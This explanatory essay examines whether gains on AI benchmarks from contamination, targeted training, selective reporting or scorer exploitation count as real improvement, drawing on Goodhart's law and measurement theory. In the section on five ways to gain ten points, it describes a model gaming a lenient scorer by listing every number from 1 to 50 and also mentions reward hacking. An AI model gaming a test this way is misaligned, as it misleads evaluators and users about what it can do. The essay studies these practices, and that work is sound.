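# Whether Gains from Gaming an AI Benchmark Count as Real Improvement

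## What benchmark scores measure and how they can be raised

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be questions to answer, pictures to label or faulty programs to repair. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights.

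Companies use benchmark scores to advertise new models, and the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks in several of its provisions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) observe in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that AI researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score.

A system's score can rise because the system has become more capable. It can also rise because the training data contained the answers, the developer trained the system specifically for that test, the developer tried many versions and published the luckiest, or the system found a way to satisfy the marking program without doing the work. Raising a score by methods aimed at the test rather than the ability it is meant to measure is usually called gaming, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. People disagree about which of these gains, if any, are real improvement.

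### How a score is computed

Most benchmark scores are averages. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits the computation into selecting the items, marking each answer, and combining the marks. In the standard method, the evaluator uses every item, marks each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not, and takes the mean, which is the accuracy.

An invented example makes this concrete. Sums-100 is a benchmark of 100 arithmetic word problems, such as: a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls; how many are left? A small program, the scorer, searches the model's reply for the stored answer, 73, and gives one mark if it finds it. Then

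score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) / 100

where each s is the mark for one problem. A model with 60 marks has a score of 60%. Its successor gets 70 marks, so the score has risen by ten percentage points, a percentage point being the plain difference between two percentages. (The number of right answers has gone up by a sixth, or about 17%, so "ten points" and "ten per cent" are not the same claim.)

### Why people read a score as evidence of an ability

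Readers take the 70% score as evidence about the model's arithmetic, since counting this particular baker's rolls is not useful in itself. That conclusion requires two inferences, which need different support.

One inference is from a model's score on the 100 problems to its performance on all similar problems. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Freiesleben and Zezulka express the same gap in terms of error. The average error on the test items is an estimate of the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, X a problem drawn at random from the whole population, Y its right answer and ℓ the marking rule. The estimate is sound if the test items are independent of the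 model (so nobody has trained it on them), are drawn independently from a single population, and are numerous enough. Sums-100 is weak on the third condition because it has only 100 items. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points.

The independence condition is the reason for the oldest rule in machine learning, which is to train on one part of the data and keep another part, the held-out test set, only for testing. The American defence research agency DARPA made this the norm in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had spent years promising more than they delivered and its staff had struggled to tell whether there was any progress. The rule has since become hard to keep because researchers put their test sets on the internet, which language models train on. *The Emerging Science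 of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the evaluator no longer knows what the model has seen. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS (2026), describes a new NIST programme that evaluates models on blind datasets.

The other inference goes from problems like these to the target ability, the skill that the benchmark's makers want the score to indicate (psychologists call it the construct). A bigger sample doesn't strengthen this inference. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) spells out an argument that papers introducing a benchmark mostly leave implicit, which is that doing task T well takes certain capabilities, so a system that does T well has modelled them. He also shows how this argument can fail. If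 a set of pictures came with statements about them, and the true statements were exactly the ones that mention giraffes, a model could get full marks without looking at a single picture. People might still be able to do the task only by looking, because they wouldn't pick up the statistical pattern, so a test that measures the ability in people may not measure it in models.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with assumptions A. Those assumptions need their own evidence.

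### How language models learn, and where test material gets in

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in stages, and test material can enter at each of them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The trained model can then continue a given text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a strong pre-trained model given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated scraps of web page. Test items usually get into the pre-training text by accident. Somebody posts a benchmark's questions online, perhaps with solutions, and the developer's web crawl picks up the page.

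In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good replies, which teaches it to answer in the expected form. The pairs may include items from a benchmark or items that closely resemble them.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces complete replies, each reply is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores may come from a second model that has learned human preferences or, in fields like mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. Test questions with checkable answers suit this method well, even if the answers never appear in any text the model reads, because only the checker needs them. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats this phase as a source of leakage separate from pre-training. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025),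 in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, add that contamination can also occur after release, through the model's interactions with users.

### Five ways to gain ten points

Suppose the old model scored 60% on Sums-100 and the new one scores 70%. The rise could have any of five causes. This section treats each one separately, but in practice a gain probably comes from a mixture of them.

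The best reason for a score to rise is that the model has become more capable. In this case, the developer added better mathematical text to the pre-training data, and the model can now solve problems of three or more steps, which it used to get wrong. It solves ten more of the benchmark's hundred problems and would do as well on a different hundred.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data. Suppose a tutoring website had posted 25 of the 100 problems with their answers, and the pre-training text included that website. The old model solved 15 of those 25. The new one solves all 25 by memorisation, which means recalling stored items rather than using a method that works on new ones. It still solves 45 of the other 75, so the total score rises from 60 to 70. Contamination can happen by accident, and Cheng and colleagues define it as an "unintended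 overlap" of training and test data. It can also involve a reworded test item, called a semantic duplicate. If the training text has a problem about a florist with 14 boxes of 12 tulips who sells 95 of them, a model that has learned to solve it can solve the baker's problem without learning anything more.

A developer who keeps every test item out of training can still study the test. Sums-100 contains only eight kinds of problem, such as stock left after a sale or two trains meeting. The developer has a program write 50,000 new problems of those eight kinds, trains on them, and gains ten marks. This practice, called targeted training, is not sharply separate from contamination, because a practice problem that differs from the baker problem only in its numbers is close to a semantic duplicate. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and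 Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for a broad family of practices that use knowledge of the test during training, and they say it is "not a malpractice". By their account, a developer can do it without writing any practice problems, for instance by choosing the mixture of pre-training text according to how trial models perform on benchmarks.

A developer can raise a published score without improving the model's ability by selecting among attempts. For example, a developer might train thirty versions that differ only in trivial ways, such as the random numbers used to start training, run each on Sums-100 and publish the best. If every version has an independent 60% chance on every problem, a given version scores 70 or more about one time in forty, and the chance that at least one of the thirty does is about 53%. Real versions tend to pass and fail the same problems, so their scores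 vary less and the developer would need more versions to have the same chance. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best keeps some real improvement along with the luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours for a link with acne produces one by chance. Although no test item entered training, the published model is not independent of the test, because the developer used test scores to choose it.

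The remaining history is scorer exploitation, which means getting credit from the scoring program without doing the task as intended. The Sums-100 scorer marks a reply correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. On the 40 problems it cannot solve, the new model writes out every whole number from 1 to 50, so it gets credit for the ten whose answers fall in that range. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call this grader gaming. They distinguish it from "solution contamination", in which a model gets the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Contamination as used above concerns only training data, so looking up answers during a test counts here as scorer exploitation.

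All five give 70% on Sums-100, and they come apart elsewhere. These are the new model's expected scores, in per cent, with the old model at 60 throughout:

| Source of the ten points | New problems of the same eight kinds, same scorer | The same new problems, marked by a person | Other kinds of arithmetic problem, marked by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater ability | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Contamination | 60 | 60 | 60 |
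| Targeted training | 70 | 70 | somewhere from 60 to 70 |
| Selection among attempts | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Scorer exploitation | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The rows for contamination and selection are identical, so testing on new problems cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires the training data or a record of how many versions the developer tried. The range in the row for targeted training reflects transfer, the extent to which a gain on one test also appears on other tests, or in work, that call on the same ability. Sums-100 cannot measure how much practice on eight kinds of problem helps with a ninth. Competition for high scores also favours whichever of the five ways of raising a score takes the fewest resources. People usually discuss this pressure as Goodhart's law.

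### Benchmaxxing and benchleaking

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which reports complete test items in some models' output, distinguishes three practices by how much of the test the training has touched. Benchmarking is evaluation on held-out examples, and its scores hold up on new or slightly altered versions of the test. In benchmaxxing, a developer optimises for the benchmark without training on the test examples, for instance by synthesising similar examples, tuning to the answer format, or guessing what a grader rewards. In benchleaking, the benchmark's own examples enter the training data as questions, reference answers or hidden tests, which are the checks that a programming benchmark runs without showing them to the model.

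Benchleaking is contamination in the strict sense. It excludes semantic duplicates, which are contamination only in the wider sense. Benchmaxxing is mostly targeted training, but guessing what a grader rewards overlaps with scorer exploitation. The scheme sorts practices by what went into training, so it leaves out selection among attempts, which adds nothing to training. Benchmarking is the proper procedure, not a way of raising a score. A gain that still appears under it is evidence of greater ability, or at least of targeted training that carried over to the new items.

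*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, defines benchmaxxing differently, as gains that come from reliance on artefacts of the benchmark instead of from a generalisable improvement in transcription. This definition depends on what the gain consists of, while the one in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* depends on what the developer did. If the model trained on the 50,000 practice problems ends up better at arithmetic of every kind, that is benchmaxxing only under the *Benchleaking* definition. Two people can easily argue about whether benchmaxxing is bad without noticing that they mean different things. The term "targeted training" describes only the method, not the worth of the gain.

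### The question about a gain

Score inflation is the part of a rise in a benchmark score that doesn't reflect a gain in the target ability. If the new model's general improvement at arithmetic is worth four points on a fair test, the other six points of its ten-point gain on Sums-100 are inflation.

Whether anyone cheated is a separate question from whether a gain is inflated. In the case of the tutoring website, nobody did anything wrong, yet all ten points are inflation. A developer who drills a model purely for a headline may still make it better at arithmetic, without caring about that. Even Hamin and Edelman's definition of evaluation cheating does not include intent. Under their definition, a model cheats when it exploits the gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

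The Max Planck essay asks whether one would prefer a worse student who was better prepared for an exam or a better student who prepared less. It argues that anyone who wants the better student has to adjust for preparation. But an employer whose work consists of exactly what was on the exam might reasonably choose the better-prepared student.

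## When a higher score counts as improvement: the main positions

Much of the dispute about benchmark gains is over what people want from a model, so it can persist even when they agree on every score. Researchers and developers hold roughly five positions.

### Performance as capability

The simplest position is that a system which answers correctly can do the task, however it learned to. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes an early version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 defined AI as making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans", with no condition on the method. Alan Turing had proposed a similar-looking test in 1950, the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay by Notes from the Circus, points out that Turing meant the game to replace the question of whether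 machines can think, and never said that it measures thinking.

The best argument for judging by performance is that other standards tend to change once a machine meets them. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple informal problem, critics answered that this wasn't thinking. If a success stops counting once people understand how the machine does it, no result could ever count. Users also mostly don't care about the method. A traveller who gets a correct translation has no reason to ask whether the sentence was in the system's training data.

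Memorisation looks like an embarrassment for this position, since recall seems different from ability. Yet Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorise in order to do well on cases it has never seen. He wanted to explain why image and text classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, mislabelled ones included, even on tasks where they get only 50–80% of test examples right. His definition compares training with and without a given example:

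memorisation of example i = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i)

If the difference is large, say above 0.5, the model gets the example right mainly because it saw that very example.

Feldman's argument starts from the long tail in natural data. Pictures labelled "bird" show many species, from many angles and in many settings, and most of these kinds are rare. A training set of n pictures will contain some kinds exactly once. A kind with a frequency of about 1/n will probably turn up again, and a model that stored the label of its one example is then more likely to get the newcomer right. Other one-off pictures are such oddities that storing them gains practically nothing. From a single example the learner can't tell which sort it has, so it does best to store both. In the simplest version of his model the result is

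expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model fails to fit)

where τ depends only on n and on how the frequencies are spread. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A learner that doesn't fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy, where the best possible error is about 15%.

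Practical results also suggest that this kind of memorisation improves accuracy. Differentially private training rules it out by limiting the influence of any single example. In results that Feldman cites, models trained this way reached 98% and 82.7% on two digit-recognition benchmarks, while the same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Private training also adds noise, so the loss of memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists further support from experiments on images and text. It also notes that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that the theory may not extend to more typical datasets.

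Feldman's theorem concerns training examples, and he measures the benefit of memorising them on fresh draws from the same population, so his result does not justify training on test answers. In his model, a memorised label helps only if the same kind of case appears again, which suggests why memorisation can be useful for some items and not others.

The performance view is weak because the word "correctly" doesn't specify which questions the system must answer. A model with the leaked answers to Sums-100 gets all 100 problems right. A defender of the view can say that the model is able to do those 100 problems, which is true but unimportant. If the defender claims instead that the model can do similar problems, the 100 right answers are not enough to show it.

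### Skill without intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then at Google, accepts the performance view under one condition. He considers a task score an appropriate measure "if and only if" the task as specified is the end goal. He thinks the score misleads as a measure of anything broader, because developers can "buy" skill by building prior knowledge of the solution into the program or by using training data.

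His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one and returns the stored action. The table works only for situations close to those it has stored, and adding entries doesn't let it generalize any further. Still, with unlimited data it could master any video game, because someone could sample the game's situations densely enough and store a good move for each.

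Chollet also explains why people find this hard to accept. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn much else. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill differently. Researchers in the 1970s expected that a machine would need planning and several kinds of learning to become a chess champion, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that carried over only to similar board games. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

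Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how much the new task differs from earlier ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word.

For the question of benchmark gains, a more serious limit of Chollet's argument is that it refutes only the inference from a high score to general intelligence, not the claim that the system has become better at the task. Someone who wants faulty programs repaired may not care about intelligence in Chollet's sense, and he calls adding data "a fair strategy" when skill at the task is the goal. His comparison of deep learning to a lookup table also rests on evidence from 2019 and earlier. He allowed that later methods might generalise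 more strongly, provided that someone measured the generalisation directly.

### Validity as support for a claim

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines for language models as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target ability. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. The measurement theorist Denny Borsboom has argued that a test is valid only if differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. By that standard, a gain that came from exposure to the questions is not evidence of greater ability, even if the test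 was valid before.

The evidence can take several forms. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't agree with those from tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 AI benchmarks.

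Benchmark developers often give little evidence that their benchmarks are valid. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear.

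Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but think it is less clear whether it measures "logical reasoning". They also think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. So a benchmark can be valid even if a particular gain on it is inflated, and evidence that supported one interpretation of last year's scores may not support the same interpretation of this year's.

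The drawback of the validity view is that nobody has fixed how much evidence is enough. When experts define an ability differently, a critic can always ask for more. People can use the view to structure an argument about a gain, but they still have to judge for themselves whether the gain is real.

### Rankings without absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues that benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which announces his book on benchmarks, he lists critics' charges of gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and writes "All of this is true." He argues that benchmarks have worked anyway because the order of models tends to carry over from one benchmark to another, even though their accuracies don't. In the years when image recognition led the field, models kept the same order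 even on newly made data. Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

For many decisions, it is enough to know which method is better. Suppose method A scores 70% and method B scores 75% on an old test, and they score 58% and 64% on a new one. The old scores were misleading as measures of accuracy, but a researcher who used them to choose B still chose correctly.

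The conditions are hard to meet, however. The 2025 position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* endorses Hardt's reading for models that learned from the same data and take related tasks, but denies that it supports comparisons between models and people. Language models don't meet the data condition because each developer chooses its own data, which Hardt sees as a threat to rankings. He adds that benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are so unstable that adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), from Hardt's own institute, reports "contradictory model rankings" even among benchmarks for similar skills. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

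Even a perfect ranking would not show the size of a gain. If every developer adds ten points through contamination, the ranking stays the same even though no model has improved. Comparing a new model's score with its predecessor's also ranks two models, and the two have usually been prepared differently.

### What practitioners say about targeted training

Some of the sharpest complaints come from people who have built these models. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported a "loss of trust in benchmarks" and called training on the test set "a new art form". He argues that this is because almost every benchmark has checkable answers and so lends itself to reinforcement learning. Teams can build practice environments with tasks similar to a benchmark's and train the model there until it is especially good at what the benchmark tests.

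Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, made a related complaint in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to the commentator Anatol Wegner, Sutskever suggested that researchers take their ideas for training environments from the evaluations and are therefore the real reward hackers. Wegner also reports that Sutskever compared a model trained this way to a student who drills competition programming for 10,000 hours.

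Karpathy and Sutskever offer informed opinions without measurements. *AI in 2025*, a forum post, calls apparent progress an "unknown mixture" of real gains, contamination and benchmaxxing, and neither of them offers a way to separate the three. Karpathy's account is also less damning than his tone suggests. A model that is unusually good at the kind of tasks a benchmark covers still has that ability, and people with similar problems will benefit from it.

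Few writers defend optimising for benchmarks outright. Heiner (2026) comes closest in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* He defines benchmaxxing as exploiting the gap between a benchmark and human preference, and asks benchmark makers for "measurements worth optimizing". On this view, a developer who trains hard for a benchmark is also training for real work, provided that the tasks, files and tools come from that work and the scorer requires exactly what the user asked for.

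Heiner also describes a task whose checker accepted only one phone number format, which the instructions didn't specify. A strong model did the task properly 80% of the time but scored 20%. Its developer could have raised that score by up to 60 points by teaching the model the expected format, without making it any better at the job. Better benchmarks are expensive. In Heiner's hypothetical estimate, 1,000 programming tasks of 60 hours each would cost $15 million, plus $5 million a year to replace a third of them. He was presenting the work of Surge, a company that sells expert-made evaluations, so he has a commercial interest in better benchmarks. His argument doesn't depend on that interest, but it applies only to benchmarks that meet his standard.

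### Four cases

Suppose a model has memorized all 144 products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, and its predecessor knew half of them. On a test of all 144, the score rises from 50% to 100%. The new model does know its times tables, since the test covers every product in them, and schoolchildren learn them by memorizing too. But the score doesn't show that it can multiply in general, because the tables include only nine of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, about 0.1%.

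Whether the gain extends to the other pairs depends on what else the model can do. To work out 47 × 86 on paper, a person recalls 4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6, then shifts and adds. A model that lacked some of these products will get better at multiplication in general by learning them, but only if it has this procedure. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) similarly argues that a model may combine rare training examples with others to handle new cases. Bean and colleagues give a real example of limited generalization. The mathematics contest AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers, and success on them wouldn't predict how well a language model handles larger ones.

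A memorised answer key is also a stored list, and Chollet's lookup table describes it equally well. But unlike 7 × 8, "question 2: D" never comes up in other work. If the model also learned the fact behind each answer, it gained a little knowledge that someone may want. Suppose a benchmark's 500 questions sample a field of 50,000 facts, and a model knows 60% of both. Learning the facts behind the answers it lacked raises its score by 40 points, to 100%, but raises its knowledge of the field only from 60% to 60.4%.

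Opinions divide more over heavy practice at fixing software bugs. Suppose a developer collects tens of thousands of old bugs from public projects, leaves out every benchmark item, and rewards the model for repairs that pass the projects' tests. If the model then repairs more new bugs, a company with a backlog of similar ones has a better tool. Chollet can agree, and add that the skill came from large amounts of training data and the developer has shown nothing about intelligence. The claim that the model is a better software engineer is broader than the claim that it is a better tool for fixing bugs, but narrower than a claim about intelligence. Engineers also design systems and interpret unclear requests, so a bug-fixing test has poor content validity as a measure of engineering skill.

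A model can also raise its bug-fixing score by recalling repairs it saw in training, which doesn't help it fix new bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The company had concluded, as quoted in Notes from the Circus, that gains on it "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities" and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

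Memorisation usually casts doubt on a score, but in the last case recall is the capability of concern. Suppose a developer tests whether a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, in order to decide how tightly to guard the model. If the model can recite the method to a user, it is dangerous whether it learned the method from a textbook or from the test's own answers. Dangerous details are also probably rare in training text, so they are the kind of material that Feldman argues a model has to memorise.

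The source of the gain still matters for other claims about the same model. If the model has memorized only the letters of a multiple-choice answer key, it has gained nothing dangerous to pass on. Recall of a hundred tested facts is weak evidence that it could guide a novice through a whole project and fix problems along the way. But a developer who dismissed the higher score as "only contamination" without checking whether the model had memorized letters or facts could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

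### Transfer to the uses a claim covers

How the model learned doesn't settle the verdict in these cases. Memory counts in full for the tables and for the dangerous facts, and for almost nothing with the answer key. The verdicts turn on whether the gain also appears in the uses that someone's claim covers. That gives a working criterion: relative to a claim, a benchmark gain counts as improvement to the extent that it transfers to the uses the claim covers. As a ratio,

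transfer = (rise in success rate across those uses) / (rise in benchmark score)

The ratio is 1 for the tables if the claim is about products up to 12 × 12. It is 0.4/40, or 0.01, for the 500-question benchmark if the claim is about the field. It is 0.4 for the Sums-100 gain in which only four points in ten were real. These figures assume that both success rates are on comparable scales, which is rarely exactly true. Evaluators usually can't sample all the uses, so they have to rely on other tests or on records of real work.

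The same criterion applies to claims about methods. If a developer says that a new training method is better, the claim covers future models trained with it. A gain that came from extra practice for the test, rather than from the method, won't reappear in those models unless they get the practice too. This is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task confounds comparisons between models.

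The criterion has a loophole, because anyone can defend a gain by narrowing the claim until the score supports it, at worst to "this model answers these 100 questions". The remedy is to settle on the claim before looking at the evidence for transfer, and to base it on what the developer or buyer wants to conclude. A company that advertises a model as better at programming has to show gains in programming as a whole, even if its benchmark tested only bug fixing.

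## Theory of how a proxy and its goal come apart

The transfer ratio measures what share of a benchmark gain is real, but it doesn't explain why the rest isn't. Economists and social scientists studied this question long before language models existed, because they also rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure directly.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

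In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose prices have followed the amount of money in circulation for years, and a government tries to hold prices down by restricting that amount. Banks and borrowers look for substitutes, and the relationship weakens. For a benchmark, the regularity is that models with higher scores have usually been more capable.

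At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell claimed more broadly that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He warned that if teachers aim at test scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching suffers. Researchers later measured how much school test scores had inflated.

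The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her example was the 2.1, an upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

Of the three statements, only Campbell's mentions damage to the underlying activity. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark gain is fake, though people often quote it as if it did. Strathern's students might all have earned their 2.1s by learning more. The degree would then be a poor guide to the differences between them, but they would all have improved.

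### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can stop it from tracking the goal. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and accepts only options with M above some threshold. For a company choosing an AI model, the options are the models on sale, G is ability and M is the benchmark score.

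The regressional effect arises because a score reflects error as well as ability. A company that buys the top-scoring model on Sums-100 favours models that are good at arithmetic, but also models that happened to suit those hundred problems, so the winner is usually less able than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with any inexact metric.

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches a range where the proxy's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Suppose the Sums-100 answer key is wrong on five problems. A model that does every sum correctly scores 95, so a model can score 100 only by giving the key's five wrong answers.

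Causal effects occur when an action changes the score without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in her gradebook raises them without teaching her students anything. The tutoring website accidentally raised a model's score in the same way when it put 25 Sums-100 answers into the model's training data.

The adversarial effect requires a second party with its own aims. In a well-known story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The makers of a benchmark want to know which model is best at arithmetic, but a developer wants to sell its model. If customers use the ranking to choose a model, the developer has a reason to train on 50,000 problems that imitate the benchmark's, even if this doesn't improve the model at other kinds of arithmetic.

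### A gain that is half real

*Embedded Agency*, an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats the regressional effect as the easiest to beat, because an evaluator who knows how large the errors are can use Bayes' rule to correct for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal effects harder to anticipate. To see how the correction works, suppose that

score = ability + error

where ability and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 0 belongs to the average model. The variance of the score is 2, of which ability contributes half, so

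expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error)) = score / 2

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a more general version of this formula. About one model in 430 scores 4 or more, and a model that scores exactly 4 has an expected ability of 2, so its lead over the average model is probably about half what the score alone would imply. The lead is almost certainly real, though, because the remaining uncertainty about the model's ability has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which puts the chance that it is below average at only about 0.2%.

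If every model's error has the same variance, the correction halves every score and doesn't change the order. This fits Hardt's view that rankings can be sound when absolute scores aren't. The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a model that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected ability of 1, while a model that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected ability of 2.

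This calculation applies to choosing among models that already exist, so a developer can't use it to claim that half of any gain is real. If a model with a score of 2 memorises enough answers to reach 4, its expected ability is still 1, because the whole increase is error.

### When errors can be very large

The result also depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

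To see the effect, keep ability as before, and give the error the same mean and variance but a heavier tail (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). Numerical integration gives these expected abilities:

| Score | Expected ability, normal error | Expected ability, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

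With heavy-tailed error, a buyer should prefer a model that scores 4 to one that scores 10. About one model in 4,500 reaches 10, nearly always because of a huge error. With normal error, scores of 10 practically never occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. Let V be the true value, X an independent error and t a threshold for the score. If the tail of X is heavy enough compared with that of V, then

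E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so extremely strong selection achieves nothing. If the tail of X is thinner than any exponential, as with normal error, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit instead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a metric is merely useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal decides which one applies.

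A percentage score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense because it stops at 100, but leaked answers can have much the same effect. Suppose one model in a hundred had access to the answer key and scores 98, while only one in a thousand of the others scores 98. Then about 91% of the models scoring 98 had access to the key.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores that two small reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is little evidence about benchmarks, where leaks are a separate source of large errors. They also concede that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, although their results for light-tailed error require independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)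 describes its formalisation as "independence-free".

### Where developers put their effort

Developers also decide what to work on, and the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of such decisions in 1991. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, if only because time is limited, so a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that a fixed wage may work better than a bonus when an important task is hard to measure.

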